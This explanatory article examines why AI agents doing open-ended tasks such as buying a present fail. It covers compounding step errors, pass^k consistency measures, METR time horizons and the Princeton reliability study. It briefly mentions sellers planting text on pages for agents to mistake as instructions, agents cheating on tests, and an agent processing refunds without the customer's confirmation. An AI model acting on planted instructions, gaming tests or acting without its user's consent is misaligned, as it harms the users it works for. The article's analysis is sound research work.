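# What limits AI agents that carry out open-ended tasks for their users

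## What an agent does for a user and where it can fail

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions over many steps. It is built around a language model, a program that has learned to produce text from very large amounts of text. A chatbot uses such a model to give answers, and the person then takes any action needed. An agent also has tools, which are connections to other software that let the model's output run a search, change a file, send a message or make a payment. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the AI company's models, treats tools as the defining feature, though it acknowledges that there is no agreed definition. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent keeps its goal from one step to the next and changes things outside the conversation. An error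 that would only produce a misleading paragraph from a chatbot can therefore lead an agent to take an action that nobody can undo.

Programmers were the first to use agents at scale, and software engineering still made up nearly half of the agent activity that Anthropic counted in early 2026. The use of agents for shopping is growing. OpenAI launched a wallet in November 2026 that its agents can pay from, and Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*, but Amazon has blocked Meta's agent from its site. Wahba (2026) reports in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* that 54% of adults have used AI for some shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle the transaction.

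### A birthday present by Friday

Suppose that on Monday someone asks an agent to find a birthday present under $60 for a sister who has taken up gardening, and to have it delivered by Friday. The person asking is the user, meaning the person or firm the agent acts for and who bears the result. The task is open-ended because nobody has fixed the steps in advance or said exactly what a good present would be.

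The Business Times' *Who picked this gift?* describes how this kind of shopping usually goes. The user gives the agent a budget and some information about the recipient. The agent makes a shortlist, compares prices, checks stock, shipping speed and return policies, and may then place the order.

An agent works in a loop. Software around the model, known as the harness, assembles a text containing the request, any standing rules, a list of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model reads this text and writes the next action, such as a search for gardening gifts. The harness runs the search, adds the results to the text and passes it back to the model. One turn of the loop, including both the action and the decision behind it, is called a step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as the model plus the harness. This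 definition matters in practice because the same model can do well or badly depending on what the harness shows it, which actions the harness permits, and when the harness makes it stop and check.

The model can take only a limited amount of text into account at one time, called its context window. Product pages are long, so after a dozen of them the harness may have to drop or summarise earlier material, and something the user said on Monday can be lost. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, suggests that the instructions most at risk are rules that come up only when the agent is about to break them, because a summary that keeps whatever looks relevant to the work in progress is likely to drop them. For example, a user's rule against saving a card with an unfamiliar shop has no bearing on the search for presents and matters only at checkout.

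By about the twentieth step, the agent has chosen a $52 pair of pruning shears from a seller whose page promises delivery on Thursday. The seller is a counterparty, meaning anyone the agent deals with who has their own interests. Many systems put an approval gate here, where the agent has to wait until a person agrees. The Polish article *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy* explains that in OpenAI's wallet, the user checks the items, the amount and the card before every payment and confirms with a fingerprint or face scan. Once the user agrees, the agent pays and the seller ships the shears.

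### Where the errand can go wrong

The agent may take a wrong action even when the request is clear and the correct information is on the page. For example, it may overlook $11 of shipping and go over the budget, or send the parcel to the address from last year's order. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists simpler errors, such as a badly formed command, a result the agent failed to take in or a failed tool call, and notes that any of these can make a whole run fail if the agent does not recover.

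The agent may also follow the instruction exactly and still disappoint the user. The shears might arrive on Thursday for $58 in total, but the sister already owns two pairs, or the user had pictured something pretty to unwrap. The problem here is the gap between what the user asked for and what they wanted. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), an economics paper on how people convey their preferences to AI, distinguishes this gap from the agent's technical errors. It cites earlier evidence that people differ a good deal in how well they can put their preferences into words. Those differences affect the results their agents get. An agent can narrow the gap by asking questions. When Anthropic looked at why its programming agent, Claude Code, stops work, it found that 13% of the stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. But each question takes some of the attention the user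 hoped to save, and a user who has never thought about whether shears make a good present may not have an answer ready.

An agent can also fail because a seller deceives it. Suppose the page promises delivery on Thursday, but the seller knows that the parcel will take two weeks. The agent has read the page correctly and understood the user, but it has acted on a falsehood that benefits the seller. Other deceptions include invented reviews, fake discounts, and text planted on the page for the agent to mistake for an instruction. A counterparty can also gain an advantage without lying. Several studies have had agents bargain with each other over consumer goods, and one of them, *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), found that users with less capable agents stood to lose significant sums to users with stronger ones.

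These failures can look identical to the user, who has no present on Friday, but they need different remedies. Checking each action against the page would catch the wrong address but wouldn't reveal that the sister already has two pairs of shears. A longer, more careful request would help avoid that mistake, but it would leave the agent just as exposed to the dishonest seller.

The agent may also lack the skill. It may not know what a keen gardener enjoys, or how to get a seller to lower a price. An agent that slipped will usually get the task right on a second attempt, while one that lacks the skill will usually fail again. Finding out which of the two caused a given failure takes an experiment. The cause of a failure also affects what to expect from the next generation of models, because greater skill would not by itself reveal a preference that the user never stated.

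### What agents can do in late 2026

General incompetence is a poor explanation for most of these failures, since a system that can finish several days of programming can certainly compare the prices of pruning shears. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures an agent's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about one hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These tasks are largely software, and performance is more uneven when success depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful,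 according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### What changes when there is money at stake

METR acknowledged in its original paper that its tests differ from ordinary work in several ways, which Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*, a critique of the tests. A computer can score every task, no other agents take part, resources are seldom scarce, and very few tasks penalize a mistake. The 2026 update added more open-ended tasks, but a shopping errand still largely lacks these features.

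An agent's mistakes are harder to undo in some tasks than in others. A programmer whose agent breaks something can usually restore an earlier version. Wang and colleagues contrast resetting a test database with sending a message, which can't be undone. An agent making a payment may also not know whether it has gone through. If the confirmation page fails to load, the shop may or may not have taken the money, and an agent that simply tries again may place the order twice. In UndoBench, a 2026 test that Wang and colleagues cite, agents that retried after a lost confirmation, without checking whether the first attempt had worked, duplicated the effect in 53% of trials. A well-known fix is to label each request so that the shop can recognise a repeat. In another test they cite, such labels cut duplicates from 28% to 4%, but both the shop's software and the agent's must support them.

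Some purchases are partly reversible. Users of OpenAI's wallet can still dispute a charge, and many shops accept returns. But a user who needs a present on Friday will still be without one if the refund comes the following week.

In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, only 0.8% appeared irreversible and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Claude made these classifications one action at a time, and much of the sample is software work, which involves long runs of small edits. A low share of irreversible steps is weak evidence that the risk to the user is low. In a shopping errand, for example, the purchase is both the goal and the one step that is hard to undo.

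Feedback also arrives late. An agent writing code can run tests, often get the results within seconds, and try again. The agent that bought the shears learns nothing until Thursday at the earliest, and it may never learn that the sister gave them away. Late or missing feedback hampers agents' training as well as their work. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and a reward strengthens whatever succeeded. Newsroom America notes that this method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

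The remaining difference between programming and shopping is that a shopping agent deals with sellers, who can profit when it overpays and so have a reason to look for its mistakes. If thousands of shoppers use the same agent, a trick that works on one of them will probably work on the rest. In a Gartner survey reported by Digiday, 39% of senior marketing leaders had already tailored product information, prices or offers to decisions by machines and agents. Most of that is presumably ordinary salesmanship. The effects are hard to predict from present evidence because, as *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out, few tests measure how agents perform among other agents, and small differences between human and AI behaviour can grow large once a whole market has adjusted to them.

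### The arithmetic of many steps

Length alone makes a task harder. In the simplest model, a task has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and the task fails if any step fails. The task then succeeds with probability p^n.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a paper on reliability in business use, shows that an agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 10-step task about 90% of the time and a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the 100-step task succeeds about 90% of the time.

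In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to show that an agent can take ln(s)/ln(p) steps before its chance of success drops to s. For an even chance of success, the limit is 69 steps at 99% per-step accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step, which would hardly show on a test of single questions, makes the feasible task ten times as long.

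An agent can achieve the same gain without a more accurate model if it corrects its errors. If it still goes wrong on 1% of steps but notices and corrects nine in ten of those errors in time, the rate of uncorrected errors is 0.1% per step, and the chance of completing 100 steps is again 0.999^100, or about 90%. On the birthday errand, the agent might see a total of $63 at checkout and go back for something cheaper, which it has to do before paying.

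Under the right conditions, correcting errors can let an agent complete very long tasks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs one at a time. The system solved the 20-disk version, which takes just over a million moves, without a single error. It made a fresh call to the model for each move and kept sampling answers until one led every other by a fixed number of votes. If the model is right 99% of the time and there is only one possible wrong answer, a lead of three votes reduces the error rate to about one in a million per move, and a lead of four reduces it to about one in a hundred million.

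However, the puzzle has a correct move at every step, and nobody gains from a wrong one. A vote among copies of a model would catch a mistake in reading the seller's page, but not a false delivery date on it, because every copy would read the same date.

Wang and colleagues offer a slightly richer model, in which an error damages a run without ending it at once, and the damaged run may then recover or fail for good. They assume a 3% chance of an error at each step and a 5% chance per step that a damaged run fails for good. With no recovery, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. With a 25% chance of recovery at each damaged step, about six in ten do. The parameters are invented for illustration, but the difference shows how much can depend on whether an agent notices that something is wrong.

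All of this arithmetic rests on assumptions, and p^n makes three strong ones. It assumes that steps are independent, but an agent that has misread the delivery date will carry the mistake into every later choice, and Sinha and colleagues found in their experiments that earlier errors can make further errors more likely. It also treats all steps as equal. In one run that Wang and colleagues examined, an agent in a simulated company took 98 actions, but the damage came from the only two that changed anything outside the agent itself, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person. Finally, the formula treats every unrepaired error as fatal, which is too pessimistic for many errands. An agent that pays $3 too much for a present has still bought the present. *The Horizon Gap* calls independent compounding a useful null model and not an empirically confirmed law, which seems right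 until tests show how real agents depart from it.

Even a correct version of the formula would cover only wrong actions. An agent with p equal to 1 would never misread a price or mistype an address, but it could still buy shears for the sister when she already has two pairs, and buy them from a seller who did not intend to ship by Friday.

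## The same task run many times

The most direct way to tell a slip from a missing skill is to give the agent the same task again. Most tests of agents run each task only once and report the share that succeeded. That average doesn't show whether the failures were slips or missing skills, which a user needs to know.

Suppose two agents each succeed on 80% of attempts, so they get the same score. One is erratic and has an 80% chance of success at every task. The other is steady, always succeeding at 80% of tasks and always failing at the rest. Someone who uses the steady agent every week soon learns which tasks to do themselves, but the erratic agent's user has to check every result, because a task that went well last week can fail today.

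*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, a measure that distinguishes these agents. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. The erratic agent's pass^8 is 0.8^8, or about 17%. The steady agent's pass^k is 80% for any k.

An older measure, pass@k, gives the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and it reverses the ranking. The erratic agent has only about a three-in-a-million chance of failing all eight attempts, while the steady agent's score stays at 80%. Programmers can often use this by running an agent several times and keeping a version that passes their tests. The same approach doesn't work for buying a present, because each successful run places another order.

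To estimate pass^k, testers run each task n times, with n at least as large as k, and count the successes, c. The estimate for that task is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. This equals C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, 4 of the 10 possible groups of three contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 40%. Cubing the observed success rate would give 51%, but that method overestimates pass^3 on average.

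The testers then average these estimates over all the tasks. If every task were equally hard, the result would be the average success rate raised to the power k. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out that even for a single task this formula requires independent runs, much as p^n requires independent steps. When some tasks are harder than others, pass^k is higher than the formula predicts, and a larger gap means the failures are more concentrated in particular tasks.

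### τ-bench and its successors

Yao and colleagues at Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, created τ-bench, in which an agent works for an online shop or an airline. Another language model plays a customer with instructions the agent can't see, such as to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed for the cheapest version. The agent can look up and change records, and it has to follow the shop's or airline's written policy. At the end, a program compares the database with the one correct final state and checks whether the agent gave the customer the required information.

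The best agent in 2024, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, succeeded on 61% of attempts at the shop tasks and 35% at the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the shop tasks was just under 25%. That figure would have been about 2% if all the tasks had been equally hard for the agent, and 61% if the agent had always got the same result on a given task. GPT-4o was therefore reliable on some tasks, failed almost every time on others, and had mixed results on a large group in between. In one failure, the agent exchanged one item straight away and then could not exchange the other, because the policy allowed only one exchange per order and required the agent to collect all the items first.

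These scores are now out of date. Leading models routinely pass 80% of the older τ-bench tasks at the first attempt, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026). Voice agents are catching up. Their best score rose from 30% to 67% in about eight months, according to Sierra's *τ-voice*.

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) is a harder successor that keeps the format but is set in a bank. An agent can solve its 97 tasks only by searching 698 internal documents, and a typical task requires about 19 of them. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank rejects any increase while a dispute is pending, so the agent has to request the increase first, but many agents followed the order in which the customer had asked.

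In March 2026, GPT-5.2 succeeded on 25.5% of attempts at the banking tasks, with a pass^4 of 9.3%. The later GPT-5.5 reached 37.4% and 20.6%. Sierra says reliability more than doubled, but the comparison depends on the baseline. With a different search tool, Shi and colleagues measured GPT-5.2 at 24.7% and 13.4%. On those figures, pass^4 was 54% of average success for GPT-5.2 and 55% for GPT-5.5, so the newer model succeeded more often but was not noticeably more consistent.

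Search is only one obstacle. When Shi and colleagues gave the agents exactly the documents they needed, the best score rose only to 39.7%, with a pass^4 of 26.8%. Errors by the simulated customer explain little of the remaining failure, since reviewers found serious ones in 4 of 194 conversations.

By early December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max had the highest average on the banking tasks, at 51.3%, and Grok 4.6 had 50.7%, according to Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*. The page doesn't report pass^k, so it is unclear whether consistency across repeated runs has improved as much as the average.

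Ranking agents by average success can also place a less consistent agent above a more consistent one. On CAR-bench's *Dev Set Leaderboard*, GPT-5.2 has a slightly higher average than Claude Opus 4.6 but a lower pass^3.

| Source | Tasks and model | k | Average success | pass^k | pass^k if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Shop, GPT-4o | 8 | 61% | just under 25% | 2% |
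| Sierra | Bank, GPT-5.2 | 4 | 25.5% | 9.3% | 0.4% |
| Sierra | Bank, GPT-5.5 | 4 | 37.4% | 20.6% | 2% |
| CAR-bench | GPT-5.2 | 3 | 68% | 53% | 31% |
| CAR-bench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 67% | 58% | 30% |

### Fifteen models, five runs per task

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton University, is the broadest study of repeated runs. The first version, published in February, covered 14 models, and the final version covered 15. They are from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and range from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7.

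The researchers used two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. The second consists of 26 of the original 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. Earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, such as a wrong answer key, and an agent that solves such a task correctly is marked as failing every time.

The Princeton team ran every task five times without changes, and also tested it with five rewordings of the request, with faults injected into the tools, and with altered data formats. They define reliability along four dimensions, borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

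- Consistency is how alike the repeated runs are in outcome, in the actions taken, and in resources such as time and cost. For outcomes, each task scores (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. Five identical outcomes score 1, a four-to-one split scores 0.36, and a three-to-two split scores 0.04.
- Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by accuracy under normal conditions, capped at 1.
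- Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches what happened. The score is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0.
- Safety is 1 minus the chance of breaking a rule multiplied by the average severity of the violations.

The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster. Recent models break fewer rules, but wrong charges and refunds remain the most common violation in the airline tasks.

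Accuracy climbed steadily over the 24 months of model releases, while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on the airline tasks and very small on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. In the current table of Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent succeeds 16.7% of the time and scores 0.69 for reliability, while the most accurate succeeds 80% of the time and scores 0.85.

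Part of that contrast comes from the scale. The weakest agent starts at 0.69 partly because it fails the same tasks every time, which counts as consistency. That leaves the index little room to rise. Between those two agents, the failure rate falls to about a quarter of its starting value, and the reliability shortfall (the distance from a perfect score) falls to about half. Reliability still improves less than the success rate, but the gap is smaller on this measure than in the raw scores.

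In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the February version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say they don't expect perfect reliability in three years, although a straight line through their results would reach it by then. They think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

The February version also had an error in its consistency formula, which gave a task zero unless all five runs had the same outcome. The scores therefore amounted to the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed, and they ranged from 30% to 75%. Even the most consistent model had different outcomes in identical runs on about a quarter of the tasks. The final version corrects the formula and blocks several ways agents could find GAIA's answers, including from copies posted online.

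### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next words and drawing from them. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at zero the model should always take the most probable word. The Princeton team set it to zero wherever the provider allowed, but the runs still differed. Servers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group and schedule their work, which can be enough to change a word. In an agent, one changed word may lead to a different search, different pages and a different purchase. Developers often use a higher temperature to get the best results, so the study may overstate how consistent agents are in ordinary use.

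Much of the variation between runs is in the details of an action. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compared repeated runs and found that agents were quite consistent in which tools they used and in what order (0.87 out of 1), but less consistent in what they entered into those tools (0.69). For example, an agent might open the refund form every time but not always enter the same amount. The order of actions was less stable in the Princeton tests, where agents repeated the types of action more reliably than the sequence.

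Rewording the request also lowered accuracy, to between 76% and 96% of normal across the 15 agents on Princeton's tracker. Tool faults did less damage, and 12 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy. Format changes, such as writing dates differently or reordering fields, also did little harm to most agents.

Rephrasing a request can cause more trouble than a broken tool. One likely reason is that a failed tool call usually returns an error, so the agent can try again, whereas a misread request produces no error. Rabanser and colleagues also found that rewording hurt more on GAIA than on the airline tasks. An airline agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, but on the open web a slightly different reading can lead the agent to search for different things, and the misunderstanding then grows. Shopping is closer to GAIA in this respect.

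A more capable model isn't necessarily more consistent. Larger models were generally more robust, but smaller ones were often at least as consistent, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

### Whether agents know when they are wrong

Unpredictable failures would matter less if the agent could warn the user about them. The Princeton team had the agent rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task, then examined the ratings in two ways.

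Calibration is whether confidence ratings match success rates, so that tasks rated at 80% succeed 80% of the time. Discrimination is whether successes get higher ratings than failures, measured as the chance that a randomly chosen success is rated above a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help a user decide which results to check.

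Calibration has improved considerably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination has improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. On Princeton's tracker, discrimination scores run from 0.54 to 0.75, and the most accurate agent has the lowest score. When the researchers set aside the airline-task results that agents were least sure of, accuracy barely improved for most models. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest ability to pick out their own failures.

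An agent that asks for approval only when it is unsure would therefore make many errors without asking. Requiring approval for certain actions, such as every payment, avoids this problem.

### Variation that does no harm

However, a user may not care whether two runs are alike. An agent might compare shops in a different order on each run and still buy the same present at the same price. For some tasks, such as suggesting presents, variety is even desirable.

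pass^k largely avoids the problem, because it counts only success. τ-bench checks the final database and the information given to the customer, so any route to the right result passes. The Princeton score does penalize different routes, but they make up only a third of consistency and therefore a ninth of the overall score. Rabanser and colleagues say that people can leave this part out when flexibility is useful. They include it because unpredictable routes are harder to audit, and they measure costs separately because an agent that uses far more computing on one run than on another is difficult to budget for.

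The steps an agent takes can also matter when the result is right. In τ-bench, an agent can break the shop's policy by processing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation and still pass if the customer wanted the return. Another customer might not want the return the agent processes this way.

A more serious limitation is that repeated runs need a clear standard of success. Yao and colleagues created one by rewriting each customer's brief until only one outcome was correct. Choosing a birthday present has many acceptable outcomes, so tests of this kind and the p^n formula account for wrong actions but not for a poor choice of present.

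### Models from the second half of 2026

Princeton has not published results for models newer than mid-2026, but several smaller studies have run newer ones repeatedly. The most encouraging is *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), which had agents look for the root cause of faults and ran two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, three times on each case. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher with Sol than with Luna. But the share solved in some runs and not others fell from 32–36% with Luna to 7–8% with Sol, so most of the improvement was in reliability.

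This seems to contradict the Princeton finding, though the measures differ. The Princeton measure gives credit for failing consistently, so a weak agent can start with a high score and gain little as it improves. The fault-finding study shows how many cases moved from "sometimes solved" to "always solved", which is closer to what a user would notice.

Other results are more mixed. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests multi-stage analysis in which the agent has to decide whether to go ahead, change course or stop. GPT-6 Astra was consistent on the tasks where it should stop. If it got one of them right once, it got it right all three times. On the tasks that called for a change of course, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, and the best scored 11%. Those agents failed because they lacked the skill, not because they were erratic.

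In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), agents experiment on a circuit's pins and then try to rebuild the circuit. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 33% of the tasks in both of two runs. GPT-6 Astra passed 28% in both, or 39% with guidance about the circuit's function. GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max had similar scores from run to run, but only because they scored close to zero each time.

The test has 18 tasks, so the difference between 28% and 39% is two tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) provides formulas for the uncertainty in pass^k, which testers could use to show how meaningful such differences are. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) adds that the overall figure can hide changes in individual tasks, and recommends comparing agents task by task. For example, an update could break a task that a user relies on without changing pass^k.

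Testing an agent only a few times can also make it look more dependable than it is. An agent with an 80% chance of success at a task will succeed five times out of five about a third of the time. Rabanser and colleagues think agents working alone on high-stakes tasks need a success rate of 99.9% to 99.999% before unpredictable failures stop mattering. A tester would need about 3,000 independent runs without a failure to show even a 99.9% success rate with 95% confidence.

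## Long tasks and the first mistake

Testers can run a task thousands of times if it takes minutes, but not if it takes days. For long tasks, they usually find the length at which an agent succeeds about half the time and estimate the rest. METR's time horizons work this way, so the figure of up to 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues gave for the best public models in November 2026 is for a success rate of about 50%. Someone handing over a purchase would want a much higher success rate, which agents reach only on much shorter tasks.

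### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts by timing people. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It then runs the agent on each task, currently six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, it fits a curve of this form to the results:

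P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, P(t) is the predicted chance of success, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P(t) is 0.5. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which P(t) is 0.8.

A horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The task must also be one connected piece of work, so METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

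The people METR times know little about the project beforehand, so its two-hour tasks are closer to two hours of work for a new employee than for an experienced one. Witkin objects that METR timed too few people and that too many of them were peers of its staff. If those people were all too slow by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but the growth rate would not change.

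The choice of tasks matters more. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. In an earlier comparison, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. At that ratio, 27 hours of programming would correspond to 16 to 40 minutes of clicking through websites, though the gap may have changed since.

Long time horizons are also hard to measure. In spring 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks took people at least 16 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The November update added longer tasks, but changing the tasks can also change the results for older models. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, its estimate rose by 55% for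 GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4.

The growth is well established. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. For the period since 2024, the January revision shortened the estimate from 109 days to 89. The November figure of 3.6 months is close to the earlier 109-day estimate.

### What even odds imply for better odds

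In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to get from the 50% horizon to any other. Suppose an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of human working time that a task requires. Its chance of success then halves each time the task gets longer by h, just as a radioactive sample halves with each half-life:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

This is the p^n formula with minutes of human work in place of steps. Solving for t shows that the longest task an agent can complete with success rate s is h × log₂(1/s). For h = 27 hours, that gives 8.7 hours at 80%, 4.1 hours at 90%, 23 minutes at 99% and just over two minutes at 99.9%.

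Measured 80% horizons are shorter than the model predicts. Forum user tdo (2025) relayed METR's original figures for GPT-5 and OpenAI's earlier o3 in *tdko's Shortform*, and Naam gives METR's 80% figure for Claude Mythos Preview in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by the half-life model | 80% horizon measured by METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
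| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | at least 5.2 hours | about 4 hours |

If the newest models have the same ratio between their 50% and 80% horizons as GPT-5, a 50% horizon of 27 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 5 hours, not 8.7.

METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending METR's curve for GPT-5 gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute, while the half-life model gives two minutes. Both are extrapolations, and the fourfold difference between them shows that the 50% horizon is a poor guide to the length of task GPT-5 would almost always complete.

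### Why the risk is not constant

Tasks of the same length differ in risk, though the half-life model treats them as equally risky. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of success had been 50% on every task, all six runs would have ended the same way on only about 3% of tasks. The pass^k results in customer service showed the same pattern.

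A mixture of easy and hard tasks also explains why the measured 80% horizons are short. The hard tasks lower the average success rate even at short lengths, so it soon drops below 80%. At longer lengths, the agent already fails most of the hard tasks, and the easy ones keep the average from falling as fast as the model predicts.

Both effects appear in real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026, agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If risk is constant, doubling the length of a task should square the success rate, which would give 21% for the longer tasks. In March, the estimated rates were 23% and 13%, while constant risk would have given 5% for the longer tasks.

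On short tasks, the model errs in the other direction and predicts too much success. It implies that an agent with a 46% success rate at around three hours has an 80% horizon of about 50 minutes, but Naam puts that horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools, so the adjustment is partly his judgment. Even so, these horizons are far below METR's, probably in part because METR chooses self-contained tasks with clear instructions.

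The type of work can matter more than its length. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the risk of failure per minute were constant, by contrast, an agent that completes 93% of 3-minute tasks would complete only 48% of 30-minute tasks.

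A user therefore can't safely infer an agent's chance of success from the length of a task. Results on similar tasks would be a better guide. The formula also leaves out how the risk changes once the agent has made a mistake.

### Marking the first mistake

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,518 agent runs step by step to find out where long runs go wrong. In 1,851 runs, the agent worked through a text-based command window, taking 33 steps on average. In another 565 it repaired real software, averaging 28 steps, and in the remaining 102 it analysed biological data, averaging 10. Some runs reached 200 steps. The agents used several companies' models, including Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi.

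A step counts as a mistake only if the agent commits to a decision rather than just looking something up, the decision is wrong given the evidence the agent has at that point, and it leads away from any path that could still complete the task. The first mistake is the earliest such step. Two people marked it independently, and a third settled disagreements. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where the first one was.

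Suppose the agent shopping for the birthday present reads "ships Thursday" as "arrives Thursday" and puts the shears in the basket. The error is choosing the shears, not opening the page. If the seller had falsely promised delivery on Thursday, the same choice would not count as a mistake, because the agent would have had no evidence against the promise. The method therefore leaves out successful deception by a counterparty.

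Errors came in clusters. In software repair, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In command-line work, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%.

When errors cluster, more runs are error-free than p^n predicts at the same overall error rate, and the other runs contain more errors each. If each step depends only on the one before, the command-window rates imply that about 11% of all steps are wrong. If those errors were independent, only 2% of 33-step runs would have none. With the clustering that Rahman and colleagues measured, about 17% would have none.

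Some of the clustering in the pooled data would appear even if each error were independent of the last, because a weak model on a hard task makes mistakes throughout. But there are good reasons to think that errors also lead to further errors. *The Horizon Gap* uses the word "coherence" for an agent's ability to keep acting on one consistent picture of its goal and plan, and an agent that has lost it will probably get several steps wrong in a row.

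In about 43% of the failed runs, the annotators found no single decisive error, and the failure built up gradually from several weak decisions.

### Frequent errors and the errors that start a failure

People located the mistakes, and a language model then sorted 6,967 of them by type and labeled each as a new error or a consequence of an earlier one. A second model's labels matched the first's reasonably well for broad types of error but poorly for the finest categories, so only the broad results are dependable.

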